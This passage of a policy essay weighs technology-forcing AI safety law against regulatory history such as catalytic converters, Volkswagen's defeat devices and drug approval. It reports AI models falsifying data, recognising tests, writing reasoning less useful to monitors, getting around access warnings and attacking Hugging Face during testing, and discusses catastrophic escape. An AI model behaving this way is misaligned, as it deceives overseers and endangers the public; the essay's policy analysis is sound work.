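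An absolute duty would come closer to Yao's assumptions, but even then the conclusions are less damaging than they sound. Whole numbers have measure zero on the number line, yet anyone can find one because people don't look for them at random, and developers don't choose models at random either. Checking whether two circuits always behave identically is also coNP-complete, but chip companies do it routinely by designing circuits that their tools can handle. Stanovsky and colleagues make the more practical objection that today's large models are too big to verify. They say that even confirming that a model will always start its sentences with a capital letter is computationally intractable.

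In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) argues that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler program that imitates the model, and measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Any explanation much simpler than the model must therefore give a different output from the model on some inputs.

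This would make it impossible to comply with a statute that required a short and perfectly accurate account of everything a frontier model might do, but a safety standard can require much less. If a machine prints a trillion random digits, no short program can reproduce the list, but an engineer could easily prove that the machine never prints a letter. Similarly, a developer might show that a model lacks one dangerous behaviour without explaining the rest of its behaviour. Rao also finds that explanations of a model's behaviour in a limited range of situations can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model.

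### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues including Bengio and Russell proposed a more hopeful programme called guaranteed safe AI. In this approach, a *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are unacceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system will meet the specification, or bounds the probability that it will. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on it.

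For a delivery drone, the world model might describe how the drone moves in wind, and the specification might forbid the drone from coming within 50 metres of a person. Engineers could design the drone's controller so that the verifier can check it. This is consistent with the impossibility results, because the engineers need a proof for only one system, which they have designed to be easy to check.

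The proof holds only if the world model is accurate, so the guarantee no longer applies if the wind is stronger than the model allows for. A proof about a frontier model with internet access would need a world model covering other people's software, including flaws nobody has found, and how people would respond to requests or persuasion. Nobody knows how to build one, so the programme does not currently offer developers a way to meet a general standard on escape.

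Formal verification may be more useful for the software that confines a model than for the model itself. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a mathematical proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The core had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but the project took about 20 person-years. A developer that ran its model inside verified software could make a stronger argument that it could control the model than one that had only tested its software. The proof would still hold only if the hardware worked correctly, and it would not prevent the model from persuading an employee to act on its behalf.

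### Whether the gap looks temporary

Measured behaviour is improving quickly, but it is hard to predict when failures might fall to one in a million. Astra's rate of serious flags in coding work was about 630 per million tasks. If each new model halved that rate, as Astra roughly did, developers would need nine or ten more generations. In Apollo's falsified-data task, however, the rate fell more than two-hundredfold, from 36 in 100 runs for Sol to 17 in 10,000 for Astra. If flags in coding work fell that fast, developers would need only two more generations. The next model may also be worse, as the release that OpenAI shelved shows.

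Methods for checking behaviour have not kept up. In the simulated coding work, Astra showed awareness of a possible test in its reasoning more than three times as often as Sol did, and its written reasoning became less useful to monitors. Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to slow relative to capabilities research. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only about half an hour to train, whereas some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

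No one has shown that the gap must be permanent, and a few more years of training could plausibly make ordinary misbehaviour very rare. Showing that a catastrophic escape is equally rare would require either a theory that predicts how a model will behave in untested situations, or confinement that works however the model behaves. Researchers are pursuing both, but falling failure rates on today's tests are not evidence of when either will be ready.

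## Whether strict standards have produced the missing technology

Supporters of strict standards argue that a binding deadline would lead companies to develop the missing methods of controlling AI sooner, because companies under legal pressure have done things they had called impossible. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) describes this strategy as mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The best-known example comes from the American car industry.

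### The catalytic converter

Car exhaust contains poisonous carbon monoxide, as well as hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, which form smog in sunlight. A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system whose coating, often platinum, helps convert these pollutants into less harmful gases. The engineer Eugène Houdry had invented a rudimentary one by the late 1950s, according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, but car makers did not adopt it. One obstacle was the lead in petrol, which ruined the coating. In 1969 the US government also accused the largest car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting that they had done so.

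Congress was dissatisfied with carmakers' progress in cutting emissions, so in 1970 it wrote limits and deadlines into the Clean Air Act itself. A company that missed them faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car it sold. The table gives emissions in grams per mile.

| Pollutant | Car without controls | Limit in the 1970 law | Original deadline (model year) | When new cars had to meet that limit |
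|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, or 1983 for some exempted engines |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 to 1996, in stages |

*Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) recounts that Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, said the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy". When the companies asked for their extra year, every car maker told the EPA that converters were not yet good enough. Chrysler predicted that a large percentage would fail after sale and that it would have to pay for the recalls. Ford and General Motors were more hopeful and offered to fit converters to all the cars they sold in California.

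William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, accepted the offer and made it compulsory. He explained his reasons in an April 1973 decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Two Japanese companies, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (the maker of Mazdas), had engines that could meet the 1975 limits without a converter, but they could not supply the whole American market. Ruckelshaus worried mainly that a rushed national launch would run into parts shortages and faulty assembly. He therefore set limits for California, about a tenth of the market, that he thought only cars with converters could meet. Elsewhere he roughly halved the 1974 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, to levels most models could meet without converters.

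General Motors fitted catalytic converters to nearly all its 1975 cars, in California and elsewhere, partly because they let it retune the engines to use less fuel. Unleaded petrol went on sale across the country so that the converters would last.

Carmakers took much longer to meet the full limits. By 1975 Congress and the EPA had postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1978, partly because the EPA feared that converters would turn sulphur in petrol into an acid mist. In 1977 Congress delayed them again and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile. *Milestones*, the EPA's timeline, records that new cars first met these amended standards in 1981. Most of these cars used an improved converter that treated all three pollutants at once. It worked only when the engine burned an almost exact mixture of air and fuel, so it needed an oxygen sensor and an on-board computer.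 In 1990 Congress restored the original nitrogen oxide limit by ordering a 60% cut from 1 gram per mile, starting with 1994 models.

Car makers could not meet the 1975 deadline across their whole range, as they had warned, but trying to meet it did not have the economic effects they had predicted. New cars in 1981 emitted about 95% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than cars without emission controls.

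### How much the law contributed

Car makers might have adopted converters eventually without the Clean Air Act, but their earlier record suggests they would have been slow. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, note that in 1961 the industry voluntarily fitted a simple valve to cars sold in California to reduce engine fumes, but did not actively develop other controls. California then passed a law requiring exhaust controls once the state had approved two devices. Car makers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by other companies, and within months the car makers announced they would have their own controls on the 1966 models.

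Lee and colleagues looked for the law's effect in patents on car emissions and safety. They found 2,108 emission-control patents that companies applied for between 1968 and 1998. Applications rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s, when Congress added no new limits, and rose again around the 1990 amendments. This fits the view that strict rules caused the research but is not conclusive. The number of emissions patents had no statistically significant link with the cost of complying, and other things, including the price of petrol, also changed in those decades. Patents also measure effort better than results. Car safety patents followed much the same pattern, but the main safety rule of the period stalled.

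Regulators ordered car makers to install automatic crash protection, such as airbags, from 1973, but kept postponing the requirement. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. By 1981 the rule had still not put new equipment into most cars, although another technology-forcing rule imposed on the same companies in the same decade had done so. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American cars in 1988.

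Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to how the government carried out the two policies. The EPA could suspend the emissions limits for only one year, after which the companies had to persuade Congress to grant any further delay. The safety agency could delay its own rule, so car makers had more reason to keep arguing with the agency. *Regulator credibility* cites Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have held back on research because it did not believe the government would enforce the law, whereas General Motors and Ford invested heavily.

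Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats both technologies as equally ready. The airbag rule also lacked a reliable crash test, as a court had found. Chrysler's doubts were partly justified too, since Congress relented twice. Converters probably went into cars in 1975 because of the interim limits, which were strict enough to require new equipment in one large state and modest enough for the government to enforce.

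### Workplace limits on vinyl chloride and lead

The vinyl chloride rule of 1974 is an even clearer success. Manufacturers had said that anything below 50 parts per million was uneconomic, according to *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, a page on industry predictions by the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, still set the limit at 1 part per million. Its technical consultant estimated the cost at about $1 billion.

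*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, later compared the forecast with the outcome. It found that the main industries had complied within 18 months and had spent between $228 million and $278 million. They relied mostly on ordinary engineering, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating dirty jobs. A new "stripping" process, which nobody had foreseen, came on the market within a year. It improved the production of plastic resin and reduced workers' exposure to the gas.

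OSHA tried something similar with lead in 1978, and its plan failed at the plants that recover lead from old car batteries. The plants had five years to reduce lead in the air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. OSHA expected many to rebuild with a new smelting process from a Danish company, Bergsoe, and hoped that a method using chemical solutions would later replace smelting altogether. The only American plant to use the Bergsoe process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The chemical method was still "on the horizon" in 1994, when most plants had not even met the old limit of 200.

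OSHA had estimated that the equipment would cost about $150 million in 1992 prices, but the companies invested $20 million at most. OSHA had wanted cleaner air, but the companies found it cheaper to rely on respirators, protective clothing and moving workers whose blood contained too much lead. These measures did reduce the number of workers over the limit for lead in their blood.

The same agency issued the vinyl chloride and lead rules under the same statute, and each set a limit that industry had not yet met. The main difference was that vinyl chloride manufacturers could comply mostly with methods they already understood, whereas the lead rule depended on new processes that were not yet commercially proven.

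### California's mandate for electric cars

In 1990 California required that 2% of the new cars the largest car makers offered for sale there in 1998 produce no exhaust emissions. The share would rise to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and the batteries of the time were heavy, expensive and slow to charge. General Motors built a little over 1,100 of its electric EV1, leased them to drivers, and later took them back and crushed most.

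In 1996, California dropped the targets for 1998 to 2002. It kept the 10% target for 2003, but later let companies meet most of it with very clean petrol cars and hybrids. After car makers sued, it rewrote the rule again in 2003 so that a company could comply partly by building a small number of fuel-cell cars. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, calls the mandate "a good example of overreach" that led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but few new vehicles. Lee and colleagues, however, credit it with encouraging very clean cars, including hybrids.

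Battery cars passed 10% of new car sales in California in about 2022, nearly twenty years late. Much of this was due to lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers first developed for cameras, phones and laptops, and whose price fell by almost 90% between 2010 and 2020. The mandate could not produce a cheap battery by 2003, but it survived in a weaker form and helped keep Tesla, then a new company, in business until batteries became cheaper. It let companies that sold more electric cars than required sell credits to companies that sold too few. In early 2013 Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million, after selling $68 million of these credits.

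California later set targets that rise to 100% of sales by 2035. In 2025 Congress and President Trump withdrew the federal permission that California needed to enforce them, and the state sued. A company that invests to meet a distant target therefore risks having a later government remove the target.

### The Delaney Clause and zero risk

In 1958, at the urging of Representative James Delaney, Congress barred regulators from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk.

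In 1958, chemists could usually find a substance in food only if it made up at least a few parts per million. By the 1980s they could often find parts per billion, and sometimes parts per trillion. Animal tests also identified more chemicals that caused cancer at high doses. The law's wording had not changed, but it now applied to traces that nobody could have detected when it was written.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve Orange No. 17 despite the clause, after calculating that the dye gave a person at most a one-in-19-billion chance of cancer. A court held that the law made no exception for tiny risks. When the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977, Congress kept it on sale. The clause also covered some pesticide residues in processed food, and a National Research Council committee warned in 1987 that it could keep a new pesticide off the market while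 older, more dangerous ones stayed in use. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm, which regulators usually take to mean less than about a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer. The clause still applies to other additives, and in 2025 the FDA relied on it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3.

Manufacturers could obey the Delaney Clause by leaving out the additive, but the clause became unworkable because it attached the same consequence to every detectable danger. An AI law could repeat this mistake by banning any model in which testers had found some ability to deceive people. Better tests would find this ability in more models, including fairly harmless ones, so developers would have a reason not to test for it. A law that set a limit on risk would avoid this problem if someone could measure the risk.

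### Volkswagen's defeat devices

From the late 2000s, Volkswagen's diesel cars in the United States had to emit no more than about 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Regulators checked this in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when a test was under way from clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

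Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from driving three diesel cars with portable testing equipment. Two were Volkswagens, and both went far over the emissions limit. The third, a BMW, mostly stayed within it, so the standard was not impossible to meet. Volkswagen had wanted to meet it without the cost and inconvenience of the emissions-control equipment that some larger diesels carried. In September 2015 it admitted cheating the tests with software, which it had fitted to about 11 million cars worldwide. The scandal cost it more than $20 billion in the United States alone, and two employees went to prison there.

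Hart points out that Volkswagen's software was itself an innovation, which weak enforcement had made profitable. A strict standard can therefore produce new technology that passes the test without protecting the public. The danger is greater for AI because a model can behave differently under test without anyone having planned it. Its developer may not know that it does this, whereas investigators could question Volkswagen's engineers and examine their software. Measuring cars in ordinary use worked, and doing the same for AI would help with common failures, but it would be a poor way to discover a tendency to cause a catastrophe.

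### Five conditions and how AI compares

Hart reviewed the research on environmental rules and listed twelve conditions that make companies more likely to respond by innovating. He found that no condition or combination of conditions guarantees success. Five conditions explain most of what happened in the cases above. The ratings in the table are judgements, and the last row rates a limit on the chance that a frontier model escapes.

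| Standard | Measurable target | Known line of engineering | Competing suppliers | Credible penalty | Regulator able to judge excuses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Two limits met 5 to 8 years late, the third about 20 |
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Met in 18 months |
| Airbags, 1970 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | About 15 years late |
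| Lead smelting, 1978 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Not met by 1994 |
| Electric cars, 1990 | Yes | No | Later | No | Partly | Nearly 20 years late |
| Escape by a frontier model | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Unknown |

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and they may not be typical because they are among the most famous. But on this evidence, a limit on escape looks more like the lead rule than the vinyl chloride rule.

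The EPA could measure a car's emissions in grams by running it on rollers, but no comparable test exists for the chance that an AI will escape. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) warns that performance-based rules can amount to no regulation when a technology is so new that experts have not agreed on standards for it. Regulators can still measure narrower failures, such as how often a model gets around an access warning. OpenAI greatly reduced that rate between Sol and Astra, so a law could set a definite target for further cuts. The public would still need protection from dangers that the narrower tests missed.

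When Congress acted in 1970, a crude catalytic converter had existed for more than ten years, and engineers knew that leaded petrol was a major obstacle. AI developers have a similar starting point for some tasks. They know how to isolate a model's computers, monitor its actions and train away many kinds of misbehaviour, and a deadline could speed up this work. But nobody has even a crude method for showing that a highly capable model will never try to escape, or a list of the problems that remain to be solved.

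A converter was also a separate part, which a factory could bolt onto a car without redesigning the rest. Software that confines a model is also separate, but alignment is not, because it depends on everything the model has learned. Exhaust gas also behaves the same way from year to year, whereas a method that works on this year's AI models may fail on next year's, so developers might need new methods to keep complying with the law.

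**Competing suppliers.** Corning, Engelhard and Johnson Matthey did not make cars, so they could only gain from a rule that forced car makers to buy converters. They also gave officials a way to check the car makers' claims. Such companies still have their own trade association, MECA, whose *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* stresses the value of fixed limits and deadlines.

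AI developers compete strongly with one another, but most of the leading work on controlling frontier models happens inside the companies that build them. An outside firm could buy a car to test a converter, but it needs access from the developer to test a new way of reading a model's internal activity, and Apollo had only three days for its tests of Astra. A legislature could help by requiring developers to give qualified outsiders more time and deeper access.

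A very heavy penalty can be less convincing than a moderate one if companies doubt that the government would impose it. The disclosure laws in California and New York do not penalise a developer for having a dangerous model, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would punish violations with prison for individuals and dissolution for companies. Judges in 1973 did not believe that the government would shut down the car industry, and AI companies may expect to be spared too as more of the economy comes to depend on them.

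A conditional prohibition depends less on punishment, since a company earns nothing from a model until officials approve it. But it gives the whole industry a strong reason to lobby for a weaker law, and the car makers' record with Congress suggests such lobbying often works.

The EPA could judge companies' excuses because it had its own test laboratory and could compel them to produce evidence. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, nobody had a full picture of what the industry could do, because the settlement of the conspiracy case had barred car makers from sharing research on emissions. The EPA built one by comparing the companies' claims at its hearings, and by 1973 it knew that Ford and General Motors were more confident than Chrysler.

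Governments have begun to acquire similar knowledge of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute has found dangerous behaviour in Astra through its own tests. An agency with that skill could tell whether a developer had left out a safeguard that its competitors use. Judging a claim that alignment will take another ten years would be much harder, because independent experts disagree about that too. Car makers and plastics manufacturers exaggerated their difficulties, so there is good reason to be suspicious when an industry says a standard is impossible to meet. In AI, however, some of the people who say that nobody can guarantee control are scientists who want stricter laws and have no commercial reason to exaggerate.

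Delay was also less dangerous in the earlier cases. When car makers missed a deadline, people breathed dirtier air for a few more years. That harmed their health, but the interim limits kept reducing the pollution, and Congress could try again. If AI developers miss a deadline and keep their models in use, a single failure during the extension might be irreversible. A standard with a deadline and extensions therefore suits AI failures that are frequent and limited. Protecting the public from a catastrophe during the wait requires keeping the most dangerous models out of use.

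### Whether companies would invest anyway

Opponents of technology-forcing argue that AI companies already have good reasons to make their models safe. Customers do not want an agent that deletes their files, and a disaster could ruin the company responsible. OpenAI held back its largest training run and shelved a finished model in 2026 without any law requiring it to.

The history of airbags gives this argument some support. Several researchers concluded that car makers installed them in the late 1980s mainly because buyers were now willing to pay for safety. The evidence is mixed. The government had also revived its rule on automatic crash protection in 1984, and Lee and colleagues found that airbag patents increased along with the cost of complying with safety rules. But an airbag protects the person who pays for the car, so manufacturers had at least some commercial reason to offer it.

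A catalytic converter mostly protects other people, so few drivers would have paid extra for one. Taylor et al. (2005) explain that industry tends to spend too little on research, and that the problem is worse for environmental technology because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Besides setting strict rules, they write, governments can create demand or pay for research. When the EPA required power stations to remove sulphur dioxide from their smoke, it also helped fund three pilot plants that tested competing designs. According to Hart, this research was vital in keeping the cost far below what the industry had predicted.

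AI safety includes both kinds of protection. Preventing an agent from deleting a customer's files is like fitting an airbag, and companies will probably keep improving at it without being told to. Preventing a catastrophic escape is more like fitting a catalytic converter, because most of the people at risk are not customers. The company would suffer too, but it can't lose more than it is worth. If a catastrophe cost $10 trillion and the company was worth $1 trillion, the company would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so it would have too little reason to prevent the catastrophe. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will accept some delay, but not that they will spend as much on preventing a catastrophe as the public would want.

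*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model to study how binding safety standards affect two kinds of company, one that creates a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. In the model, a weak standard for the second company alone can make the product less safe than no standard would. This could happen if the creator spends less on safety because it knows the other company must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

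This is a reason to place the duty on frontier developers as well as on the hospitals and banks that use their models. But the result assumes that the regulator can set a minimum level of safety and strictly penalise any company that falls below it. For catastrophic escape, regulators can't yet set that minimum, and no government has committed to strict penalties.

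## The costs of waiting and the pull of competition

If a strict standard does not quickly produce the missing technology, a conditional prohibition leaves the public without the models that developers are barred from releasing. Supporters think the wait is worth it to avoid a catastrophe. Opponents reply that waiting achieves nothing if a rival company or country goes ahead anyway.

### Waiting for drugs

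American drug law is a conditional prohibition. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug after sending the FDA evidence that it was safe, unless the agency objected in time. Since 1962, companies have also had to show that a drug works and get the agency's approval before selling it. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, yet few people say that the law requires the impossible.

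The FDA can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. The best-known harmful drug is thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began selling in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children worldwide were born with serious defects, often missing or shortened limbs. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, withheld approval and kept asking for better evidence until doctors abroad discovered the harm in 1961. The drug still harmed at least 17 American children, partly because the company seeking US approval had already given samples to doctors.

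Kelsey prevented a disaster by refusing to approve thalidomide, but she did so under the 1938 law, which required companies to show only that a drug was safe. The case is therefore strong evidence for checking safety before sale, but weak evidence for also requiring companies to prove that a drug works.

In 1973, the American economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of delay. He found that companies had introduced more than 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards. To see whether the law had helped by keeping useless drugs off the market, he checked whether sales of new drugs before 1962 had fallen as doctors learned from experience. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions would have.

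Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues reported that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no such rule on effectiveness. The law therefore probably explained only part of the decline. Thomas McGuire and colleagues doubted that sales could show whether a drug worked. The FDA's review of older drugs supports them. By 1984 it had ruled about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, although doctors had gone on prescribing many of them. Peltzman was probably right that the law kept some good drugs from patients, but he underestimated what patients gained.

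In 1992, after protests by people with AIDS, the FDA adopted a compromise called accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if it then runs a trial to confirm that the drug helps patients. This brought HIV drugs to patients sooner, but a company already selling its drug has little reason to hurry the trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. The confirming trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. Congress now lets the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval.

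An AI agency could similarly accept a low rate of minor failures as an indirect sign of safety. But it would have no equivalent of the confirming trial, because a catastrophe could be rare enough that years without one would prove little. If one did occur, it would show that the approval had been a mistake only after the harm was done.

### Where AI differs from medicine

A drug's side effects fall mostly on the person who takes it, usually on a doctor's advice, though thalidomide also harmed children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. An AI model that escaped its developer's control could harm people who had never used it or agreed to any risk.

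An AI law that covered only sales would not be enough, because AI models can do damage before they are sold. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while still being tested, whereas a failed drug does little damage in the laboratory.

While Kelsey waited, thalidomide sales in Europe provided the evidence she needed without endangering Americans who stayed at home. A dangerous AI model, however, can cause damage across borders, so a country that waits is fully protected only if other countries wait too.

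### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows how much depends on rivals. Waiting *t* years is worth the cost when

(1 − *q*)(*p* − *p*′)*L* > *tB*

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster if developers go ahead now, and *p*′ is the chance if they wait. *L* is the loss a disaster would cause, and *B* is the benefit the public gives up in each year of waiting. *q* is the chance that a rival goes ahead anyway, in which case waiting makes nobody safer.

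This example uses invented numbers. As in the earlier example on the burden of proof, a disaster costs $10 trillion and each year of waiting costs $100 billion. Here, a two-year wait would reduce the chance of disaster from 5% to 2%. If no rival goes ahead, waiting costs $200 billion and prevents an expected loss of $300 billion (3% of $10 trillion).

| Chance that a rival goes ahead (*q*) | Expected loss prevented | Cost of waiting | Worth waiting? |
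|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300 billion | $200 billion | Yes |
| 20% | $240 billion | $200 billion | Yes |
| 33⅓% | $200 billion | $200 billion | Break-even |
| 50% | $150 billion | $200 billion | No |
| 90% | $30 billion | $200 billion | No |

Two legislators could agree on how dangerous AI is and how valuable its benefits are, yet vote differently because one puts *q* at 20% and the other at 50%.

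The other numbers can matter even more. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, waiting is worthwhile unless *q* is above about 93%. If two years of waiting would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, it is not worthwhile even if every rival waits too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that even a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would not be "remotely acceptable", Scripps News reports. On the invented figures, a two-year wait that removed a 0.1% risk would be worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than $200 trillion, which is well over a year of world output. Someone who fears human extinction might put the cost even higher.

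Waiting reduces the risk only if researchers learn something useful in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine of insight", and that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is plausible for failures that current models show, but less certain for those that appear only in more capable models.

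The formula makes two other debatable assumptions. One is that waiting loses the whole benefit, but if a rival sells a similar model, customers can get much of the benefit from the rival. If they get all of it, the world loses nothing by waiting whenever a rival goes ahead, and *q* no longer affects the decision. The formula therefore suits a government that counts only its own country's gains better than it suits someone who counts everybody's.

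It also assumes that the rival is no more dangerous than the developer that waits. Suppose the rival's model has a 7% chance of causing a disaster instead of 5%. Waiting then reduces the risk by three percentage points if the rival also waits, but increases it by two if the rival takes the lead. The break-even value of *q* falls from a third to a fifth.

### What the companies have done

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing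 development*.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the danger thresholds in its policy. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that they posed little risk, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic also might not be able to provide some of its planned safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible".

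Anthropic had therefore set itself a standard that it could not reliably measure and might never meet alone. It considered making the later requirements easy to satisfy, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. Because the policy was voluntary, the company could release itself from the promise, whereas a developer bound by a statute would have had to persuade the legislature to change the law.

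The promise had never been as firm as many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that earlier versions of the policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same threshold. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. Williams and Freund think being honest about such limits is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything in return, whereas Anthropic added regular public reports on risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

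The February policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for a strong safety argument, as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can contain the risk, it will wait until its safeguards match theirs. In terms of the formula, it will wait when *q* is low. If every company adopted this policy and expected the others to go ahead, none would wait, even if they would all rather have waited together.

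The change shows what Anthropic believed about its rivals, but it is weak evidence that the belief was correct, because the company had a commercial interest in believing it. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work later in the year without waiting for the other. At the Security Council, Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, a broader commitment than any in the February policy.

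However, short delays are cheap. Under the invented figures, a six-week delay like Anthropic's costs about $12 billion. Even if *q* is 50%, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by about a quarter of a percentage point. The pauses therefore provide little evidence about whether a company would wait two years while its competitors took its customers.

### The call to slow down together

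In a September essay, Amodei proposed slowing the whole industry. He feared AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also thought a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside each company with employee-like access. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek similar agreements with authoritarian states.

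According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

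The companies may also need the government's help to slow down together. Amodei described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging", and competitors that agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. Each company would also have to check that the others were keeping the agreement, which is the evaluators' main purpose. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

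A statute could solve much of this problem within one country. If it bound every American developer and the government enforced it, no company would lose customers to an American rival by waiting, and *q* would depend mainly on foreign developers. A company that says it cannot slow down alone is therefore giving a good reason for a law that slows everyone. Williams and Freund similarly argue that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

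Amodei now wants such a law, with speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. But in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show how much his objection depends on competition, and how much on the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

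### The United States and China

In September, Trump dismissed the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". His administration opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's proposal too. The *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, as quoted in the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

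Nevertheless, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. They then agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), said the aim was for the two sides to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents and compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

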